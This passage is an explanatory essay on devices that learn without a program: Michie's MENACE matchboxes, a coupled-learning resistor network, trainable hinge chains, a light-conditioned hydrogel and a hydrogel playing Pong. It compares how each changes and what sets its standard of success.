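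People asking a different question can reasonably choose a different criterion. *A Matter of Time* (2026), for example, contrasts a target that a designer assigns to a machine with the goal of continuing to exist, which a living organisation generates for itself. On this view the thermostat has no goal of its own, although it still turns the heating on when the room cools.

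## Matchboxes, circuits and gels that learn without a program

In 1961 the British computer scientist Donald Michie used only matchboxes and coloured beads to build a machine that played noughts and crosses, always moving first. He called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. Unlike an ordinary thermostat, it changed its responses according to their results.

*Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning* (Michie, 1963) describes MENACE as having 287 boxes, one for each position the opening player can face, with rotated or mirrored versions counted as the same position. Later accounts, such as Chalkdust's *Menace*, give 304 boxes. Each colour of bead stands for a move to one empty square. To make a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward. The colour of the first bead to reach the V-shaped partition at the front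 determines the move.

When the game ends, the operator adjusts the beads in the three or four boxes that supplied the machine's moves. After a win, the operator adds three extra beads of the colour played to each box, and after a draw, one. After a loss, the operator removes the bead that was played. This is Thorndike's law of effect applied to a series of choices. Ellson's pendulum got immediate feedback on whether a response was correct, whereas MENACE gets one result for a whole game. Michie reasoned that the last moves probably affect that result most. He therefore started the opening box with four beads of each colour, the boxes for the machine's second move with three, those for its third with two and those for its fourth with one, so that adding or removing a bead makes more difference late in the game.

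Because the board is symmetrical, there are only three different opening moves, to a corner, a side or the centre. The table shows the opening box over five imaginary games.

| Game | Opening move and result | Corner beads | Side beads | Centre beads | Chance of opening in the centre next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 4 | 4 | 4 | 33% |
| 1 | Corner, loss | 3 | 4 | 4 | 36% |
| 2 | Centre, draw | 3 | 4 | 5 | 42% |
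| 3 | Side, loss | 3 | 3 | 5 | 45% |
| 4 | Centre, win | 3 | 3 | 8 | 57% |
| 5 | Centre, loss | 3 | 3 | 7 | 54% |

A box for the fourth move may hold three beads, one of each colour. One win raises the chance of the winning move from a third to two thirds, and one loss permanently removes the move played, even if the mistake that lost the game came earlier.

Michie plotted the machine's first tournament against a human as a line that fell one level for each defeat and rose one for each draw and three for each win. For longer trials he simulated the boxes on a Pegasus 2 computer, using a slightly different scoring rule, at about one game a second. When both sides moved at random, the opening player won about twice as often as the other. A learner playing against a random opponent improved, but did not become unbeatable in either of two runs. Michie thought the rewards and punishments were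 almost certainly too strong, so that the program reached conclusions too quickly and never entirely lost them. When both sides learned, they played at a nearly expert level after a few hundred games.

The matchbox rule can also turn early luck into a lasting preference. If every game ended in a draw, each draw would add a bead for the opening just played, and the machine would come to favour some openings even though they had produced no better results. Michie's revised program avoids this by comparing each result with the average of past results. A draw then counts as a success after a run of defeats, counts as a failure after a run of wins, and changes nothing after a run of draws.

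### What the operator does

A person finds the boxes, judges the result and moves the beads, which raises the question of whether MENACE itself learns. If a new operator who could follow the instructions but had never seen the game took over halfway through a tournament, the machine would play as well as before, whereas with a fresh set of boxes it would go back to playing at random. What the machine has learned is therefore in the beads, and the operator only follows the rules, like the person in Searle's Chinese room.

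But the boxes only store changes that the operator makes, whereas the tabs in Ross's maze car switched when the car itself hit a wall. The operator's work is mechanical too, as the Pegasus program showed, but some other part of the system has to do it. That part also has to apply a standard of success, which Michie chose when he counted a draw as a good result. Someone who rewarded losses could train the same boxes to lose.

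### Two copies of a circuit

A later machine learns without anyone moving beads. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues (2021), in *Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, built a network of 16 variable resistors, each with its own small circuit for changing its resistance. The experimenters apply voltages at some junctions as inputs and read the voltages at others as outputs. Current divides among the resistors in the way that dissipates the least power, so nothing has to calculate the outputs. Training means finding resistances that produce the right outputs.

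The network exists in two identical copies. The free copy receives only the inputs. The clamped copy receives the same inputs, but a supervising computer also holds its outputs at voltages a little nearer the right answer. If *V*_F is the free output, *V*_D the desired one and *η* a number between 0 and 1, the clamped output is

*V*_C = *ηV*_D + (1 − *η*)*V*_F.

Each resistor's circuit then compares the voltage across the resistor in the two copies. If the voltage is larger in the clamped copy, the circuit raises the resistance one step in both copies, and otherwise it lowers the resistance one step. A step is about 781 ohms, and each resistor has 128 possible values.

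A circuit with two resistors in series shows why this works. The top is at 5 volts, the bottom is at 0, and the junction between them should be at 3.75 volts. Both resistors start at 50,000 ohms, so the free junction is at 2.5 volts. With *η* at one half, the computer holds the clamped junction at 3.125 volts.

| Resistor | Voltage across it, free copy | Voltage across it, clamped copy | Change in resistance | Resistance after one step |
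|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 2.5 | 1.875 | Down | 49,219 ohms |
| Lower | 2.5 | 3.125 | Up | 50,781 ohms |

The free junction rises to 2.54 volts. After 32 such steps, the resistors are at 25,000 and 75,000 ohms and the junction is at 3.75 volts. Neither resistor's circuit has any information about the target or the other resistor.

The rule comes from a theory called coupled learning, which *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020) set out for any network whose physics minimises a known quantity. Pulling the outputs away from where they would settle takes extra power, 0.27 milliwatts instead of 0.25 in the example. Each change of resistance reduces the extra power that the clamped state needs, so the free state moves towards it. When the two states coincide, the error is zero and, in theory, the changes stop.

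In practice the resistances do not stop changing completely, because the circuits cannot reliably compare voltages that differ by less than about 0.01 volts. When Dillavou and colleagues tried the two-resistor version, both resistances kept drifting after the output was right, but their ratio, which the training had produced, hardly changed.

They gave the network of 16 resistors three kinds of task:

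- It had to deliver 3 volts at three outputs when the inputs were 5, 1 and 0 volts. The mean squared error fell by a factor of more than 10,000.
- It had to produce two different weighted sums of two input voltages. After training on 400 examples, its error on 20 others had fallen by a factor of more than 100.
- It had to sort iris flowers into three species from four measurements of their petals and sepals. It trained on 30 flowers and classified over 95 per cent of another 120 correctly. A standard statistical method reached 98 per cent.

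In the iris experiment, the computer set the target for each species by averaging the network's own responses to the training flowers of that species, so the network started above the one-in-three accuracy expected by chance. But its improvement carried over to the 120 test flowers, which were not used in training.

The network also recovered from damage. Dillavou and colleagues removed five resistors, one every hundred steps, choosing ones whose loss caused a jump in the error. Each time, the remaining resistors settled at new values that performed the task. Ashby's homeostat also recovered from altered connections, but its switches changed position without any indication of which direction would help. In the network, the local comparison determines which way each resistor's circuit changes it. Sixteen resistors with 128 values each have about 5 × 10³³ combinations, far too many to try blindly.

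*Physical learning beyond the quasistatic limit* (2021) lists only three tasks for the supervising computer: applying the inputs, measuring the free outputs and applying the nudged outputs. The computer also triggers the clock that makes all the resistors change together, but the clock may be unnecessary. In simulations with 143 resistors, *Desynchronous Learning in a Physics-Driven Learning Network* (2022) found that training still succeeds when each resistor updates only some of the time. The computer still needs the right answers, which the experimenters supply.

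### Hinges that take on a shape

The same method works for mechanical structures. Du, van Mastrigt and colleagues (2025), in *Metamaterials that learn to change shape*, trained a chain of motorised hinges joined by an elastic skeleton. A metamaterial is a structure whose behaviour depends on how its repeated units are built and connected more than on what they are made of. In the free state, the experimenters bend one hinge and let the others settle. In the clamped state they also fasten the others in the desired shape with screws. Each hinge then adjusts its stiffness *k* by

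Δ*k* = −(*γ*/2)(*θ*_C² − *θ*_F²),

where *θ*_C and *θ*_F are its angles in the two states and *γ* sets the size of the step. A hinge that has to bend further in the clamped state becomes softer. If it bends 20 degrees when free and 60 when clamped, its adjustable stiffness falls from 0.100 to 0.095 with the settings Du and colleagues used. A second rule of the same kind adjusts how strongly neighbouring hinges affect each other.

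A chain of six hinges learned to form a U when the experimenters bent its third hinge by 60 degrees. After ten rounds, its mean squared error was below 1 per cent. A chain of eleven hinges formed the letters of the word LEARN in turn, each replacing the last, and a chain of 48 formed the outline of a cat.

Storing several shapes at once is harder. In an ordinary elastic structure, the influence of one hinge on another is the same in both directions. If the structure is trained so that bending the second hinge bends the fifth the same way, bending the fifth cannot bend the second the opposite way. Motors can break this symmetry because they supply energy. A motorised chain stored the four different letters of the Dutch word LEREN together, and the letter it formed depended on which hinges the experimenters bent and how far. In simulations with random targets, a ten-hinge chain could learn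 only one target with symmetrical connections. With asymmetrical connections it could learn three, or four if each hinge could also communicate with the hinge two places away.

This chain only loosely fits the idea of a material that learns without a program, because each hinge contains a microcontroller, a small computer that stores the two angles, calculates the new stiffness and makes the motor imitate it. With the power off, only the fixed stiffness of the skeleton would remain. *Towards Engineering Material Neural Networks* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole field, that many trainable structures still need electronics or a person to adjust them, and recommends replacing both with mechanisms in the material itself.

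Some devices have come partway to learning without a program. The beam in *Physical learning in reprogrammable metamaterials for adaptation to unknown environments* (2025) has 16 elements, and a magnetic actuator can switch each one between two stiffnesses in about a tenth of a second. A latch then holds the element in place without power. Under the same load, the real beam switched its elements in a different order from a simulated one. The real beam's small imperfections affect how it bends and therefore which elements switch, so nobody has to measure them first. Lyu, Weima and colleagues stored the results of training in the arrangement of a polymer's molecules (*Trainable soft electronics with memory in liquid crystal polymers*, 2026), although an ordinary digital controller did the training.

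### A gel that melts in the light

In a gel that Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2019) describe in *Programmable responsive hydrogels inspired by classical conditioning algorithm*, the material both makes and stores the change. Heat stands for Pavlov's food, a mixture of red and blue light for the bell, and melting for salivation. The gel contains gold particles and a substance that turns acidic in blue light. Conditioning works as follows:

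1. Before training, the gel melts if someone warms it above about 33°C. The light alone does not melt it, because it absorbs too little of the red light to get warm enough.
2. The experimenters apply heat and light together. The heat melts the gel, which frees the gold particles to move, and the blue light makes the liquid more acidic. The particles then link up into chains.
3. The gel cools and sets with the chains inside it.
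4. The chains absorb red light strongly, so the light alone now heats the gel enough to melt it.

Neither stimulus has this effect by itself, because heat alone leaves the particles repelling one another and light alone leaves them stuck in the gel. The order also matters, as it did in Hull's heated tubes. If the heat comes before the light, the gain in absorption is only about 70 per cent as large and the light does not melt the gel. Animals also learn poorly when the bell follows the food, presumably because the bell then predicts nothing. In the gel, the cause is instead that the liquid thickens as it cools, which slows the particles down. The order would probably matter less in a gel that cooled more slowly.

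The imitation of extinction is weaker still. The experimenters inject chemicals that make the gel strongly alkaline, which breaks up the chains, instead of repeating the light without heat. One of the chemicals then slowly turns the gel acidic again, so the chains re-form over about 20 hours. Repeating the light alone would presumably do the reverse of extinction, because it melts the conditioned gel and makes it acidic, and chains form under those conditions.

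Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gel's behaviour is inspired by conditioning but mechanistically different from it, and that the two stimuli are not independent, because the light acts by producing heat. Rashevsky's 1931 idea that learning is a kind of hysteresis fits the gel almost literally. But the change isn't adaptation, because melting in the light is no better for the gel, or for any purpose in the experiment, than staying solid.

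### A gel that plays Pong

The video game Pong provides a standard for judging performance, which the conditioned gel lacks. In the single-player version, a ball bounces around a rectangle and the player moves a paddle up and down one side to block it. In *Electro-active polymer hydrogels exhibit emergent memory*, Strong, Holderbaum and Hayashi (2024) connected the game to a disc of polyacrylamide gel containing mobile ions.

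The researchers first showed that the gel keeps a trace of past voltages. A small current through it rose to 2 milliamps when they switched on a stronger field nearby, then gradually increased to 2.4 as ions gathered. When they switched the field off and on again, the current immediately returned to the level it had reached before, because the ions gather much faster under a field than they spread out without one.

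For the game, a computer divides the court into six regions and applies 20 volts to the part of the gel that matches the ball's region. Three other pairs of electrodes measure the current at places that stand for the top, middle and bottom of the paddle's side. The computer fits a parabola through the three readings and moves the paddle, which covers a third of the court's height, to the height where the parabola peaks. If the court is 1,000 units high and the scaled readings are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 at heights of 167, 500 and 833, the paddle goes to about 556.

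Strong and colleagues ran 21 games and analysed the first 2,000 seconds of each, since the current gradually destroys the gel. These are the changes they found, averaged over all the games:

| Measure | Start or low point | Best |
|---|---|---|
| Balls hit in the middle region | 50% | 60% |
| Balls hit in the bottom region | 79% | 87% |
| Hits before a miss | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Average number of rallies lost without a single hit (smoothed) | 0.23 | 0.19 |

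The paddle rarely missed in the top region at any stage, probably because of a bias in the equipment. The increase in hits before a miss had a *p*-value of 0.00041. That figure probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the test pools rallies from the same gels and its later period includes the peak of the curve.

The experiment had three controls. In the first, a simulation based on the recorded data, the computer mixed up the three readings. In the second, it applied the voltage to the wrong parts of the gel, and in the third it applied no voltage. Rallies were far shorter in all three controls. None showed a significant improvement, and performance became significantly worse over time when the readings were mixed up.

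These controls make it unlikely that ageing alone explains the improvement. The gels with misplaced voltages also carried current for the whole game but did not get significantly better. The change in the gel seems to help only when it corresponds to where the ball has been. But most of the advantage over the controls was present from the start, which Strong and colleagues attribute to the computer's rule for placing the paddle. Experience added less than one hit per rally.

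Whether the gel learns depends on how missing the ball affects it. *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience* describes the experiment that inspired this one, in which living neurons played Pong and received feedback that depended on how they played. That feedback proved important for their learning. The gel receives no reward or punishment. Its ions gather where the voltage has been, and the paddle tends to go where the ions are. This improves play because the computer happens to use the ion readings in a suitable way. When the readings were mixed up, the same movement of ions made play worse.

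Two further experiments could help show whether a gel learns from the results of its own play. The first would give a gel the voltages from another gel's game, so that it received accurate ball positions while its own output affected nothing. If it then played as well as an experienced gel, the results of its own play would not have mattered. None of the three controls tests this, because each scrambles or removes information. The second would reverse the connections halfway through a game. A system that learned from its misses should eventually recover, as some of Di Paolo's simulated robots did, but a gel that only records where the ball has been should not.

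The researchers' claim is mostly about memory. A University of Reading web page, *Hydrogel brain learns to play pong*, claims learning in its title, but Strong told ScienceAlert that the next step would be to show specifically that learning is occurring. ScienceAlert compared the gel's memory to the crease a pillow leaves on a cheek. The comparison conveys how passive the process is, but a crease, unlike the gel's memory, does not improve performance at a task. *Intelligent matter consisting of active particles* (2025), a review, treats the gel as a reservoir computer, a system in which a complicated physical process transforms the input and a separate readout turns the result into an answer. On that description, the ability to play belongs to the gel and the readout together.

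### Where the standard comes from

The table compares the main devices by how they change and what counts as success for them.

| Device | What sets the standard | Does the change last? | Can it be reversed? | Does it carry over to new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matchboxes | Michie's scoring of results | Until someone moves the beads | Yes, unless a colour has run out | Only to rotated or mirrored positions |
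| Resistor network | Target voltages from a computer | Until the next training | Yes, by retraining | Yes, to new flowers and new input voltages |
| Hinge chain | The shape the experimenters fasten it in | Until the next training, with power on | Yes, by retraining | Probably only to larger or smaller bends of the trained hinges |
| Conditioned gel | Nothing | Yes, without added chemicals | Yes, by making it alkaline | No, it depends on the chosen light |
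| Pong gel | The game and the computer's paddle rule | For a while, until the ions spread out or the gel breaks down | Probably, as the ions spread out | Not tested |

The resistor network does best on new cases because its outputs vary smoothly with its inputs, so a flower with nearly the same measurements as a training flower gets nearly the same voltages. MENACE keeps every position in a separate box, so what it learns about one position does not affect the others. In a network of ordinary resistors, however, the response to two inputs together is the sum of the responses to each, so the network cannot give a high output for either input alone and a low one for both. *Understanding and Embracing Imperfection in Physical Learning Networks* (2025) uses a later network with nonlinear resistors, whose responses need not add in this way.

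The material does not determine what counts as success in any of these devices. The current in the circuit settles where it wastes least power, but it does this just as well in an untrained network as in a trained one. The ions in the Pong gel move so as to reduce its free energy, whether the paddle hits the ball or misses it. These physical tendencies explain how the devices change or respond, but they do not make one result better than another. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind* applies the argument from self-maintenance to materials with memory, including gels, and treats their adaptive responses only as possible precursors of cognition.
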